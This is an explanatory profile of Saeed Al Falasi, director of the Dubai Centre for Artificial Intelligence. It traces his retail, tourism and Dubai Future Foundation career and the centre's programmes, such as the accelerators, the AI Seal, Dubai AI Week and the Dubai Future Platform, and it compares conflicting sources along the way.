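# Saeed Al Falasi, Executive Director of the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence: career, responsibilities and public statements

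## Who is Saeed Al Falasi, and what did he do before joining the Dubai Future Foundation?

Saeed Al Falasi is an Emirati official who runs the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI), an office that helps Dubai's government departments use AI. He studied computer science and information technology, but before 2018 he spent most of his career in retail and tourism, first at a private company that opens luxury shops in the Gulf and then at the government bodies that organise Dubai's shopping festivals. He moved to the Dubai Future Foundation (DFF), now the centre's parent organisation, in March 2018.

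Sources differ on his exact title. Business Today Middle East's *Saeed Al Falasi, Executive Director, Dubai Centre of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists him among fifty regional AI leaders and notes that he also directs two older Foundation ventures, Dubai Future Accelerators and Area 2071. The Arabic press calls him "director". Al Ittihad (2026), an Abu Dhabi daily, did so in June, as did the Dubai daily Al Bayan on 10 November, in *«منصة مستقبل دبي».. الإمارة تروي حكايتها من الميدان* (2026). The Al Bayan article is also the latest evidence that he holds the post. The Dubai Future Foundation's *FEEL*, the page for a leadership course that began in October 2025, lists him as Executive Director at the Foundation and Director of the centre. "Executive Director" is therefore probably his grade at the Foundation, which he does not head and where the head of special projects holds the same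 grade.

Dubai is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each emirate has its own ruler and departments alongside the federal government, so Al Falasi works for Dubai, not the UAE as a whole. Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, is also the federal prime minister. His son Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed is Dubai's crown prince and heads the Executive Council, which steers the emirate's departments. He also sits in the federal cabinet as deputy prime minister and minister of defence. Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد يدعو 500 من الكفاءات* (2026) listed all of these titles for Sheikh Hamdan in October.

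Sheikh Mohammed launched the Dubai Future Foundation, which gives 2016 as its founding year. The Foundation runs the Museum of the Future, a research team, an academy, robotics labs, a venture capital fund and DCAI, the arm that brings AI into government services, among other things, according to its *Drive Dubai 10 Years Ahead*. Sheikh Hamdan chairs its board of trustees, a position he held when he announced DCAI in June 2023, according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Dubai Media Office still listed the position among his titles in April 2025. The Foundation's chief executive, Khalfan Belhoul, told Harvard International Review in *The City of the Future* that it acts as "an enabler for all emerging tech".

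### Names and sources

Saeed Al Falasi's name appears in several forms. A Dubai Tourism press release carried by Zawya (2016) gives it as "Saeed Mohammed Measam Al Falasi", while Images RetailME's *Dubai Festival City to reveal its newest attraction on December 26* has "Mohammad Mesam" for the same man in the same job. Al Falasi is a common surname in Dubai, and he is not Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi, a UAE minister, or Saif Humaid Al Falasi, who ran the energy company ENOC at the time and is also quoted in the 2016 release.

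Nearly everything public about Al Falasi's life before 2018 comes from two biographies. MBRF's *Saeed Measam Al Falasi* is a speaker's page that the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Knowledge Foundation posted for its Knowledge Summit in December 2018. It lists both his tourism job and his job at the Dubai Future Foundation, which links the full name used in his tourism years to the man at the foundation. Stackforce's *Saeed Al Falasi* is a recruitment site's copy of a professional profile. The text reads as his own (one job "taught" him something, and his career has been "a lesson"), and the lengths of service listed for his current posts date the copy to early 2026. The profile is much more detailed, and only it gives dates and figures. Those figures are his account of his own work, and he probably supplied the material for the summit biography too, so agreement between the two is weaker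 confirmation than it looks.

### Education and first job

The two biographies agree on where he studied and in what fields, but not on which degrees he received. The profile that Stackforce copied lists a Bachelor of Science in computer science from the University of Colorado Denver (1999 to 2002) and a "Master of I.T Executive — MBA & IT" from Bond University, on Australia's Gold Coast (2004 to 2005). MBRF's biography lists a Bachelor of Engineering in Computer Science from the University of Colorado, without naming a campus, and a Master of Science in Information Technology from Bond. It gives no years.

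The bachelor's discrepancy looks like a copying error. The master's discrepancy is more significant, because "MBA & IT" implies a business qualification as well as a technical one, while "Master of Science" does not. A record from Bond would settle the matter, but neither biography cites one. The Foundation's course page and the World Economic Forum's *Saeed Alfalasi* don't mention any degree.

Only MBRF records his first job, as a data network engineer at Dubai Internet City, a business park for technology companies. It is the only purely technical job in any account of his career, and MBRF gives no dates for it. The profile's list of jobs starts in July 2006, so he most likely worked as an engineer between finishing his first degree in 2002 and that month, with the year at Bond falling in the same period.

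The totals given for his experience fit that guess only loosely. MBRF credited him with over 15 years by the end of 2018, which means he started in 2003 or earlier. Business Today Middle East's "two decades", counted back from 2026, gives a start in about 2006 and seems to leave out the engineering job. The Dubai Future Foundation counted 24 years in 2025, which would put the start at about 2001, before he had finished at Colorado by his own dates. It described all 24 as experience in "digital transformation, emerging technologies, and business innovation", although they include his work in menswear boutiques and festival sponsorship.

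### BinHendi Enterprises, 2006 to 2009

From July 2006 to November 2009, Al Falasi was vice president for business development at BinHendi Enterprises, a Dubai family group with interests in fashion, watches, jewellery, hospitality and property. The company has traded since 1974, according to Naukrigulf's *Binhendi Enterprises*, and emphasises its record of introducing foreign luxury brands to the UAE.

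According to the account that Stackforce copied, he was in charge of business development, projects and IT across the company. His main job was to choose international brands, make the business case for bringing them to Dubai, negotiate with their owners, find mall space and oversee each shop from design to opening. He names Hugo Boss, Calvin Klein, Brioni, Zilli, Porsche Design and the watchmaker Jacob & Co, along with several restaurant concepts. He counts more than 35 new outlets, in places such as the Dubai Mall, the Mall of the Emirates, Yas Island in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain City Centre.

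MBRF confirms the post and five of the six brands, and extends the territory to the rest of the Gulf and India. But it describes his task as expanding a portfolio "consisting of" those brands, which could mean that BinHendi already held some of them and that he opened more shops. The profile gives more of an impression that he brought the brands in. Both could be true of different brands, but neither text shows which ones he brought in.

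According to the profile's single line on the IT side of the job, he linked the tills in 160 shops to the company's back-office systems. Such links let a retailer's head office see sales and stock without waiting for each shop to report. Judging by that number, the existing chain was large compared with the 35 or so outlets he says he added. Of all his work before 2018, this most resembles his current job, which largely involves getting one technology working across many separate offices.

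Al Falasi writes that his job in those years was to find an arrangement that let brand owners, property developers, regulators and the people who run the shops all go ahead, even though they want different things. He describes his government work in almost the same terms.

The profile then lists nothing for about twenty months, from November 2009 to July 2011, and none of the other biographies covers that period.

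### Dubai's tourism and festivals bodies, 2011 to 2018

In July 2011 Al Falasi joined Dubai's tourism administration, where the profile has him in three posts:

| Post | Dates in the profile |
|---|---|
| Policy and sector development expert | July 2011 to July 2012 |
| Director, strategic alliances | June 2012 to April 2018 |
| Executive director, retail and strategic alliances | December 2015 to March 2018 |

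The last two overlap by more than two years, most likely because he was promoted at the end of 2015 and never closed the older entry. This fits the release on Zawya and the report in Images RetailME, which both gave him only the executive director's title in December 2016. The profile also lists him as a director at the "Dubai Festivals and Promotions Establishment", but the tourism department's release gives the agency's old name as Dubai Events and Promotions Establishment and its new one as Dubai Festivals and Retail Establishment. He seems to have combined the two names.

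The agency organises citywide sales seasons. The best known is the Dubai Shopping Festival, a month or so of discounts, raffles and concerts each winter. Al Falasi's department found companies to sponsor the festival and, by his account, also handled retail permits and promotions. He says he negotiated partnerships worth more than 50 million dirhams (about $13.6 million) in revenue for the Shopping Festival, the Dubai Food Festival and the summer sales, but he doesn't say over what period. MBRF mentions only "multi-million dirham partnerships".

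The release on Zawya for the festival that opened on 26 December 2016 does support his list of sponsors. It includes seven of the eight partners he names, all except Mastercard, if one counts Emaar through its Dubai Mall and Nissan through its local distributor. The release also shows that he inherited much of this business. The airline Emirates had sponsored the festival from the start, Dubai Duty Free since 1996, and the mall owner Majid Al Futtaim for almost two decades. The developer Meraas was in its fourth consecutive year as a sponsor, so that run began during his time there. It is impossible to tell how much of the 50 million came from new sponsors and how much from renewals.

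After his promotion, Al Falasi's job covered retail policy as well as sponsorship. In 2016 the tourism department reviewed how well Dubai competed as a place for tourists to shop, then drew up a strategy with the emirate's economic development department and the industry. Tourism Breaking News' *Dubai cements global shopping destination image* lists its concerns as shoppers' views of Dubai, prices, the mix of products, the shopping experience, e-commerce and digital technology. MBRF credits Al Falasi with overseeing the strategy's implementation, but not with writing it.

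The most visible product was the Retail Calendar, a single yearly programme of festivals, sales and clearance periods that the department could advertise abroad. Al Falasi writes that he led its creation in 2017, and that it added shopping periods around Chinese New Year, Diwali and the return to school, as well as a three-day "super sale". However, the calendar launched with the Shopping Festival on 26 December 2016, so 2017 was its first full year.

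His part in the calendar is harder to check. When the department announced it, its director general, Helal Saeed Al Marri, presented it as joint work between government and business, and Tourism Breaking News did not mention Al Falasi. The launch-week release on Zawya quotes him, but he is thanking sponsors. A leading role is plausible for the agency's executive director for retail, but the evidence for it is still his own word. The calendar has lasted, and Dubai Media Office's *Dubai launches 2026 Retail Calendar marking 10 years of festivals and experiences* announced the tenth edition.

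His largest figure from these years is more than 700 million dirhams (about $190 million) in sales in 2016 and 2017, which he writes resulted from promotions with two trade associations, one for gold and jewellery and one for shopping malls. The shops received this money, not the agency. He does not say how much they would have sold without the promotions, and jewellers in a city known for its gold trade would surely have sold a good deal anyway.

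## What did he run at the Foundation, and how did he come to lead the AI centre?

Al Falasi's main job at the Foundation from March 2018 was Dubai Future Accelerators, a programme in which government entities set problems and technology companies compete to solve them. The Foundation had run three cohorts, or rounds, since September 2016, and the fourth began the month he arrived. Khalfan Belhoul headed the programme before he became the Foundation's chief executive, according to Buzz's *Bringing the future forward*. No source gives a date for the handover to Al Falasi, but he was speaking for the programme in the press by the end of the fourth cohort.

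His title varied at first. Entrepreneur Middle East's *Government Entities And Startups Partner Up For The Fourth Cohort* calls him "Executive Director for Projects of the Future". In December 2018, MBRF listed him as "Executive Director of Future Platforms" for a talk presenting the accelerator as a role model. By the sixth cohort, in 2019, Gulf News' *Nine start-ups from around the world make an impact* was calling him executive director of Future Design and Acceleration, and that title remained in use. His own profile applies it to the whole period since March 2018. The earlier two may be different translations from Arabic or old names for the same division, since he was promoting the accelerator under all three.

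### How Dubai Future Accelerators works

A cohort usually lasts nine to twelve weeks. AREA 2071's *Your Invitation to Be a Part of Creating the Future* (2021), a report on the Foundation's work and meeting space in Dubai, sets out the steps:

1. A government entity, or sometimes a private company, works with the Foundation to turn a problem into a challenge.
2. The Foundation publishes the challenge online. Companies from any country can apply if they have a tested early version of a product.
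3. The Foundation interviews applicants and draws up a shortlist, from which the entity picks the company it prefers.
4. The chosen companies come to Dubai and work with the entity's staff on a pilot or a proof of concept, a smaller demonstration that an idea can work.
5. The companies present their results at a demo day, and the entity decides whether to sign a commercial agreement or pay for a further trial.

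Some of the challenges were ambitious. In the fourth cohort, Dubai Police wanted to reduce the rate of violence by 25% in 2021 and to use AI in responding to emergencies. The Foundation offers on its *Dubai Future Accelerators* page to pay for flights and accommodation for up to two people from each company, and it takes no shares in return. The attraction for a small company is direct access to officials who could become customers.

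Accounts differ on when the pilot takes place. According to the 2021 report, it happens during the cohort. According to the Foundation's page, the company spends the cohort agreeing on what the pilot will cover and then pitches it to the entity's decision-makers. Belhoul told Buzz that pilot testing follows a contract at the end. Nine weeks is a short time to build something and try it in a working department, so the programme's count of "pilots" may well include some demonstrations that never reached the public.

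The companies and officials meet at Area 2071, a 100,000-square-foot space at Emirates Towers. Its name refers to the UAE's hundredth anniversary. Besides the accelerator, it houses startups, company laboratories and government offices. Al Falasi writes that he "helped establish" it, but Sheikh Mohammed announced it in May 2017, ten months before Al Falasi joined the Foundation, so he must mean its later development. Maha Al Mezaina headed Area 2071 in June 2019, according to Dubai Media Office's *AREA 2071 hosts 20 global startups worth AED4 mln*. Al Falasi probably ran the division above her.

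### One pilot: the government's stockrooms

One of the better-documented pilots from his time concerned government inventory. In 2018 Smart Dubai, then the emirate's digital government office, asked for a way to cut by 30% the time and money that government entities spent on planning and buying stock. Noor Alnahhas, an entrepreneur whose previous business had worked only in oil and gas, took this on. Khan told the story in *Generation Start-up* in late 2019, largely in Alnahhas's words. Alnahhas said that within nine weeks his team had built a proof of concept that cut planning and purchasing time by 85% and stock management time by 87%.

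The work led to a new AI company, nybl. In July 2019 it signed an agreement with Smart Dubai to supply every government entity that holds inventory. The Dubai Health Authority was to be the first, and its system was due to go live in the last week of December.

AREA 2071 places the pilot in the fifth cohort, in autumn 2018, while Khan and Khaleej Times' *Star Tech* (2022) place it in the fourth, in spring 2018. The autumn date fits better with nybl's founding in November 2018. Al Falasi was at the Foundation during both cohorts.

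The reported savings are inconsistent. One passage of the 2021 report gives 30% as the reduction the pilot achieved, while another gives 30% as the target and 85% as the result. According to the same report, the agreement saved 37 entities 100 million dirhams (about $27 million), but Alnahhas told Khaleej Times that it saved about 100 million dirhams a year. Neither source explains the calculation. The time savings come from a nine-week demonstration, so they don't show what happened once many departments had to use the system every day.

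In July 2020 Smart Dubai and the Health Authority upgraded Smart Inventory, an application that tracks medicines, and expected the upgrade to cut transaction times by 30%. This sounds like the same project as the nybl pilot, but Dubai Media Office's *Smart Dubai Collaborates with Dubai Health Authority to Upgrade ‘Smart Inventory’ Application* does not mention nybl. A long profile of the company by Ahmed (2023), in *Competitive Advantage*, covers its software for oil wells, flow meters and pumps, but not the Dubai contract. The pilot produced an agreement, as the programme intends, but there is no public evidence that all 37 entities ever used the system.

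### What the programme's figures show

In the profile that Stackforce copied, Al Falasi sums up the accelerator as eight completed cohorts with 260 startups from 39 countries. He adds that the startup work has seen 45 companies established and over 600 jobs created. The profile dates from early 2026, but apart from the number of startups these are the figures in AREA 2071's report of May 2021. They also go back to 2016, so they include work that predates him. The report breaks down the first seven cohorts:

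| Cohort | Dates | Companies | Government partners | Memoranda signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September to December 2016 | 30 | 7 | 19 |
| 2 | February to April 2017 | 35 | 12 | 28 |
| 3 | October to November 2017 | 47 | 13 | 36 |
| 4 | March to May 2018 | 37 | 11 | 27 |
| 5 | September to November 2018 | 40 | 12 | 26 |
| 6 | March to September 2019 | 37 | 8 | 27 |
| 7 | January to April 2020 | 29 | 6 | 6 |

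Of these 255 places, 112 went to companies that took part before Al Falasi joined. The memoranda are statements that two parties intend to work together, and are usually not contracts. Their number dropped sharply in the seventh cohort, when the pandemic forced the programme online partway through.

The Foundation's totals do not agree. The report lists 290 startups and more than 180 memoranda. *AREA 2071 Hosts Over 800 Events*, a Dubai Media Office release about the same report, lists 288 startups from 34 countries and 153 memoranda, and elsewhere refers to 227 startups in seven accelerator programmes. Al Falasi's figure of 260 matches none of these. Some of the difference may come from companies that took part twice, as Khan says nybl did.

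His phrase "45 companies established" could also be misread. In the release, the 45 are companies that opened offices in the UAE, and many of them already existed elsewhere.

According to the release, the programme produced 89 pilots, roughly one for every three startups, and 27% of the startups signed contracts with the entities or companies that had set the challenges, for a total of 36 million dirhams (about $9.8 million). That is about 78 startups averaging some 460,000 dirhams ($126,000) each, enough to pay for a longer trial or a modest system but probably not a service across the whole government. A further 125 million dirhams came from agreements with other organisations in the UAE, which 90% of the startups supposedly made.

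The Foundation has not published how many of the 89 pilots became lasting services, how many the entities abandoned, or what the programme cost. It also does not explain how it counted the 600 jobs or say whether they lasted. All the figures come from the Foundation or from participants, and no independent evaluation appears to exist.

### His other programmes

Al Falasi's profile lists three smaller responsibilities under the same post. The first is Dubai Future Labs, which develops and tests robots and other automated machines. The second is the UAE Regulations Lab, which the Foundation created with a federal ministry to help companies whose products do not fit existing rules. Belhoul told Buzz that the lab can give such a company a temporary permit while it tests its product. The third is the golden visa for entrepreneurs, a long-term residence permit that Area 2071 offered founders among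 its benefits. The profile does not explain his part in the visa or the Regulations Lab, which both also involve the federal government.

### The launch of the AI centre

Sheikh Hamdan launched the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence at Area 2071 on 8 June 2023. Its founding aims centred on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. He wanted Dubai's government to be "the best in the world" at deploying AI and encouraged its employees to start using generative tools.

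The launch announcement, which Dubai Media Office published, set the centre targets of training 1,000 employees from more than 30 government entities, starting "dozens" of pilot projects and supporting more than 20 startups. Arab News' *Dubai government invests in AI to improve efficiency and service delivery* (2023) led with the training and the pilots. The announcement gave no deadlines for these targets and did not define a successful pilot.

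Under its wider remit, the centre would work on legislation and study the ethical and social effects of generative AI. Inside government, it would use AI to simulate the effects of new policies, predict what residents need from public services and evaluate programmes. It would also bring officials, companies and universities together to develop applications, which was close to what the accelerator already did.

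The Foundation, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority, the Dubai Media Council and the Dubai Digital Authority were to oversee the work. The heads of all four attended the launch, as did the federal minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama. The announcement does not name Al Falasi, either as the centre's director or among the guests.

### The evidence for his appointment

Al Falasi's name first appears with the centre twelve days later, on 20 June 2023, when Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for AI to establish dedicated taskforces within 30 government entities* reported on the centre's first meeting and quoted him as its director. He said the taskforces would bring together Emirati staff with AI skills, study projects that entities developed with the centre, and look at suitable rules for government use of AI. This supports the June 2023 date in his profile. He had the same title that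 September in Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for AI’s Accelerator Programs attract 615 startups from 55 countries*, about an accelerator that the centre ran with his existing programme. By October 2025 his title was "Executive Director of DCAI" in Dubai Media Office's *Second Edition of the DCAI Accelerator Program*.

There seems to be no public notice of Al Falasi's appointment in English or Arabic. Dubai publishes such notices for some senior officials. When Sheikh Hamdan promoted Salem Humaid AlMarri to run the emirate's space centre, he issued a formal decision for publication in the Official Gazette, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed appoints Salem Humaid AlMarri as DG of MBRSC*. But AlMarri became director general of a separate organisation, while Al Falasi took charge of a centre within the Foundation where he already worked, so the Foundation most likely appointed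 him internally. There is no public record of who chose him, the exact date, or whether anyone else was considered.

The reasons for choosing him also have to be inferred, but he was an obvious candidate. He had spent five years pairing government entities with technology companies, and the new centre was opening in the building where he did that work. Much of it already involved AI. In the sixth cohort, for example, the electricity and water authority worked with the company Dive on software to recognise customers' faces and emotions, and later prepared to test it at its head office. His computing degrees may also have helped, but no official source gives them as a reason.

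He kept his old post while leading the AI centre. In January 2024, seven months after the centre opened, Dubai Media Office's *100 university students participate in inaugural ‘Academia Accelerators for the Future’ program* still listed him as Executive Director of Future Design and Acceleration. The students spent six weeks using AI tools on five government problems, ranging from information for investors to treatment plans based on patients' genomes. Dubai Future Accelerators organised the programme with Hult International Business School, and the AI centre supported it, so Al Falasi was in charge of two of the bodies involved. His profile lists both posts as current, and Business Today Middle East still listed both in June 2026.

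## What is he responsible for now?

Al Falasi's main job is still to get Dubai's government entities to use AI, a role he took on in June 2023. In the profile that Stackforce copied, he lists five key programmes: a network of Chief AI Officers (officials who lead AI work inside government entities), the Dubai AI Seal (a certificate for companies), Dubai AI Week, an accelerator, and a competition in writing instructions for AI models. In October 2026 his centre added a platform for parents, and in November he directed a planning exercise called the Dubai Future Platform.

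Sheikh Hamdan ordered or approved several of these programmes, and official releases usually quote him, a minister or the Foundation's chief executive. Al Falasi describes his role as coordinating the entities, working with international partners and judging what institutions "can actually absorb". He seems mostly to carry out decisions that others announce, though he may well have helped to prepare them.

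### AI staff in government entities

The centre announced its first programme, a set of AI taskforces in 30 government entities, in June 2023 on Sheikh Hamdan's orders. The taskforces were to help carry out the centre's projects, share knowledge between entities and work with private companies. Al Falasi said that their members would also develop AI applications for their own departments.

It isn't clear how far the taskforces progressed. The Dubai Media Office release first says they "have been formed", but its headline and Al Falasi's quote both put their creation in the future. The release doesn't give the number of members or name the 30 entities. A year later, the office's long report on the centre's first big conference didn't mention the taskforces, but it did mention a new group of officials, the Chief AI Officers, who may have taken over some of the same work.

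Sheikh Hamdan approved the appointment of 22 Chief AI Officers in June 2024, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai is rapidly strengthening its position as a global AI hub*. On 29 April, he had launched the Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence, an annual plan for spreading AI through the emirate's government and economy. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the federal AI minister, told a conference that September that Dubai had identified, assessed and appointed the officers in less than a month. He presented this as a quick response to the US government's plan to have such an officer in every agency, according to Combs's *Dubai's tech experts, not technocrats will decide AI's future, says minister*. Recruiting 22 outsiders in that time would be hard, so most of the officers probably already worked for the government.

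Their duties are vaguer. The official purpose of the appointments was to strengthen the use of AI in government operations, and the title implies that each officer leads this work in one entity. Dubai AI Week's *Outcomes of the Week* reports that Google Cloud announced a training scheme for them with the Foundation in April 2025. It also quotes Sheikh Hamdan promising to evaluate every government entity on how it builds AI into its operations and the skills of its staff. Such an evaluation would give the officers something to be accountable for, but he did not say who would carry it out.

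Al Falasi's profile credits him with the network that connects the officers. There is no evidence that he selected them or that they report to him. They probably answer to the heads of their own entities, in which case he would have to persuade them, much as he had to persuade departments to join the older accelerator.

### The accelerator and the pilots

DCAI ran its first accelerator in 2023, jointly with Dubai Future Accelerators. According to Dubai Media Office, 615 startups from 55 countries applied for 30 places, which means that about one in twenty got in. The programme lasted eight weeks at Area 2071 and had two tracks, both about generative AI:

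- **Government services.** Startups worked on improving existing services, creating new ones and helping government employees use generative tools.
- **Media and communications.** Startups worked on producing and distributing content, analysing data and personalising advertisements.

A committee of AI specialists was to evaluate the projects. The tracks were broader than the challenges in the older accelerator, which gave startups more freedom but made success harder to measure.

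Al Falasi's part in this programme is better documented than his part in most others. He spoke for it when the Media Office announced the 30 places in September 2023, describing it as a way to get foreign technology companies working with Dubai's departments. The announcement came before there were results to report. A second edition followed in October 2025.

DCAI published a report, *15 AI Use Cases in Government*, in April 2025. By then, Dubai had piloted 75 AI projects to improve operations and public services, according to the Dubai AI Week summary. The report's title suggests that the centre chose 15 of them as examples. The total meets the target of "dozens" that the centre set at its launch, if all 75 count as its own. But the summary attributes them to Dubai, and it doesn't show how many came from the accelerator or how many departments kept using the product after the pilot.

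### The Dubai AI Seal

The accelerator brings new companies to the government, while the Dubai AI Seal helps departments judge companies already on the market. DCAI developed the Seal to "classify and endorse trusted AI providers in Dubai", according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai AI Week to return in April 2026* (2025). The word "classify" suggests that the centre grades companies as well as approving them. The Seal is also meant to help government entities work with companies that develop or deploy AI.

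The first companies received the Seal during Dubai AI Week in April 2025. Neither Dubai Protocol nor the event's summary names them or gives their number. The pool of possible applicants is large, since DCAI counted more than 800 companies in Dubai specialising in AI in an earlier study. Of these, 72% were startups or small and medium-sized businesses, and 48% mainly developed AI software.

The Dubai Media Office release on that study is less clear about how many of the companies are based in Dubai. According to one passage, 66% had chosen the city as a global hub for testing and applying AI. According to another, two-thirds had chosen it as their headquarters. A company can test and apply AI in Dubai while having its headquarters elsewhere.

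If departments rely on the Seal when they choose suppliers, Al Falasi's centre has influence over who wins government work. His profile lists the Seal among the programmes he leads, but does not state whether he influences decisions on individual certificates.

### The AI Retreat and Dubai AI Week

Sheikh Hamdan met the 22 new officers at the AI Retreat, a conference held in June 2024. DCAI organised it with the National Program for Artificial Intelligence, and more than 2,500 officials, specialists and business leaders took part, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed announces that AI Retreat will become annual fixture* (2024). Participants held roundtables at the Museum of the Future on funding, computing infrastructure, data rules and skilled workers. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia ran workshops at Area 2071.

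Sheikh Hamdan announced that the Retreat would become annual and set the next one for 29 April 2025. It took place a few days earlier than planned, as part of the first Dubai AI Week, and was much smaller, with just over 150 attendees according to Dubai Protocol. The large audiences went to other events that week, and the Retreat became a meeting for policymakers and senior specialists.

DCAI organised Dubai AI Week, which ran from 21 to 25 April 2025. The official total is more than 30,000 participants from over 100 countries, at ten main events with some 700 speakers. A third of the participants were pupils and students from 60 schools and other institutions in Dubai, who took part in their own AI week. The total appears to be the sum of attendance at separate events, because three of them reported about 10,000 people each, so anyone who went to two events may have been counted twice.

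Other organisations ran much of the programme. Dubai AI Campus, a cluster of AI companies, organised the Dubai AI Festival with the emirate's financial centre, and the events company Polynome Group ran a technical conference called Machines Can See. Many of the week's 30 or so announcements had little to do with DCAI. The largest was a 2 billion dirham (about $545 million) data centre that the telecoms company du plans to build with Microsoft. DCAI's job as organiser must have been largely to bring these events under one name and timetable, similar to what Al Falasi did for Dubai's shopping seasons with the Retail Calendar.

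However, the official accounts barely mention him. Dubai Protocol quotes Sheikh Hamdan and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Foundation's managing director, and the event's own summary quotes around twenty speakers, but neither mentions Al Falasi. The evidence that he led the week is his profile and his position as head of the organising body.

### The prompt engineering competition

The Global Prompt Engineering Championship is a contest in writing prompts, the instructions people give a generative AI model. Entrants compete in four categories (art, video, gaming and coding) for prizes totalling 1 million dirhams, or about $272,000. The second championship took place during Dubai AI Week 2025 and attracted nearly 3,800 participants from 125 countries, according to Dubai Protocol.

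According to the Dubai AI Week website, 24 finalists compete before 12 expert judges. The site lists 2,000 registered entrants, so it may refer to a different year or an earlier estimate. With nearly 3,800 entrants, fewer than one in 150 would reach the final. The contest does little directly for government departments, and its main value to DCAI is probably publicity and contact with skilled people abroad.

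### What happened to Dubai AI Week in 2026?

At the end of the 2025 event, Sheikh Hamdan ordered a second Dubai AI Week for April 2026, with twice as many events. DCAI was to organise the week, scheduled for 6 to 9 April, according to Dubai Media Office's *Second edition of Dubai AI Week 2026 to take place*. The plan included another AI Retreat, meetings between Chief AI Officers from government and business, and sessions on subjects from health to the environment.

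Dubai AI Week almost certainly did not take place on its planned dates in April. The National's *Art Dubai 2026 shifts to May with more focused and flexible format* (2026) reported that by mid-March organisers across the region were postponing events because of Iranian attacks. *Dubai crams events delayed by the war into autumn* (Albarakati, 2026) described how the war had pushed the city's spring events into the last four months of the year. There seems to be no report of Dubai AI Week going ahead in April, and no public notice of its cancellation.

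The strongest evidence is the later dates of Dubai AI Week's events. Middle East AI News' *Dubai AI Week 2026 to convene government and tech leaders* listed the Dubai AI Festival for 7 and 8 April, but Abigael's (2026) *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* covered the festival on 26 October. The AI Retreat moved to 18 November, when it opened a new event called Dubai Future Week.

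Dubai Future Week ran until 21 November at Emirates Towers and the Museum of the Future. The Foundation created it to bring its established events together, according to Dubai Media Office's *Under Hamdan bin Mohammed’s directives, Dubai Future Week to be held*. The week covers more than AI. Emarat Al Youm's *10 آلاف مشارك في أسبوع دبي للمستقبل* (2026) reported more than 10,000 participants. It took over at least one important part of Dubai AI Week, but it is unclear whether it has permanently replaced that event.

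This year's Retreat was a closed meeting of government and industry leaders about moving from AI experiments to everyday use. Khalfan Belhoul, the Foundation's chief executive, asked them a series of questions, including who the customer is once AI agents trade with one another. Pereira (2026) reported in *Dubai asks what happens the day after AI becomes normal* that officials took the questions back to their teams and were to return with answers at the next Dubai Future Week. Her report does not mention Al Falasi.

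The April programme also listed the prompt championship, without a date. Dubai Future Week had a contest for AI and robotics talent, The Challenge, with a grand prize of 1 million dirhams, according to Emirates 24/7's *Dubai Future Week to bring global AI and robotics talent to Dubai* (2026). The Challenge may be a successor to the championship, but the matching prize money could be a coincidence.

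### GenDubAI

In October 2026 DCAI launched GenDubAI, a digital platform that helps parents understand how their children use AI. TradeArabia's *Dubai launches first family AI literacy platform* (2026) presented it as the first of its kind in Dubai. The centre's founding aims concerned government departments, their employees and their suppliers, so a service for families considerably extends Al Falasi's responsibilities. The centre had already moved some way in this direction with the school events in 2025.

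### The Dubai Future Platform

Al Falasi has a more visible role in the Dubai Future Platform, a one-day exercise on the last day of Dubai Future Week. He directed the exercise, for which Sheikh Hamdan ordered the Foundation to invite 500 professionals to help plan the emirate's future. English-language coverage, such as Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan invites 500 professionals to take part in Dubai Future Week* (2026), calls it "500 Future Minds". Both names refer to the same event, since the date, the number of people and the five groups match.

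The 500 consisted of 100 people from each of five fields:

- teachers
- frontline responders
- entrepreneurs who founded their businesses in the UAE
- specialists in economics and finance
- urban planners and architects

In his interview with Al Bayan eleven days before the event, Al Falasi said that the main criterion for choosing participants was practical experience in one of the five fields, and that the organisers were not looking for any particular nationality. The fields all affect residents' daily lives. He did not say who would choose the participants or whether people could apply.

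The exercise was to imitate participants' real working conditions and ask them three questions about each field: how they see its future, what its main challenges are, and what prevents progress or would make success possible. A team from the Foundation would then record the discussions and study the answers in light of the government's priorities. Al Falasi justified this method by arguing that people who do a job every day notice problems that may not appear in reports, and that senior officials can connect those problems to long-term policy.

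The event took place as planned on 21 November, according to *500 خبير وقائد من 5 قطاعات يضعون تصورات عملية لمستقبل دبي* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM published in Al Bayan. Participants discussed the three questions in groups and compared their proposals. At the end they presented practical commitments for the next twelve months, and the organisers named the participants "Dubai Shapers".

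WAM's account doesn't describe any of these commitments or any specific proposal, or explain whether anyone will check on the participants during the year. WAM published it on the day of the event, before the Foundation's team could have studied the answers, and no resulting plan seems to be public as of early December. So far the exercise has produced promises from individuals, and it is too early to tell whether it will affect government policy.

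### His posts in late 2026

His assignment to the Platform may have ended with the event, or it may end once the team has studied the answers. His other two posts are long-standing.

| Post | Held since | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Director of DCAI, also given as Executive Director | June 2023 | Al Bayan, 10 November 2026 |
| Director of the Dubai Future Platform | 2026 | Al Bayan, 10 November 2026 |
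| Executive Director of Future Design and Acceleration, in charge of Dubai Future Accelerators and Area 2071 | March 2018 | Business Today Middle East, June 2026, for the two programmes; Stackforce, early 2026, for the title |

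## What has he said about AI in government and its risks?

Al Falasi's public statements on AI are mostly about getting government departments to use it well. His comments on risk have been about ethics and data handling. He does not seem to have spoken publicly about the dangers of more advanced AI.

He has given his views in three interviews, with the business news site Zawya and the dailies Al Ittihad and Al Bayan, as well as in a few quotes in official releases and his own profile. The two most useful releases are Dubai Media Office's account of his centre's first meeting and one from Dubai AI Week, which TahawulTech published as *Dubai govt achieves major efficiency gains through AI*.

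| Date | Source | Occasion or subject | Form of his remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2023 | Press release, Dubai Media Office | DCAI's first meeting | Direct quotes |
| 11 June 2024 | Interview, Zawya | AI Retreat | Direct quotes and paraphrase |
| April 2025 | Press release, TahawulTech | Report on AI in government | Direct quotes |
| Early 2026 | Profile, Stackforce | His career | Apparently his own text |
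| 3 June 2026 | Interview, Al Ittihad | The UAE's position in AI | Paraphrase, in Arabic |
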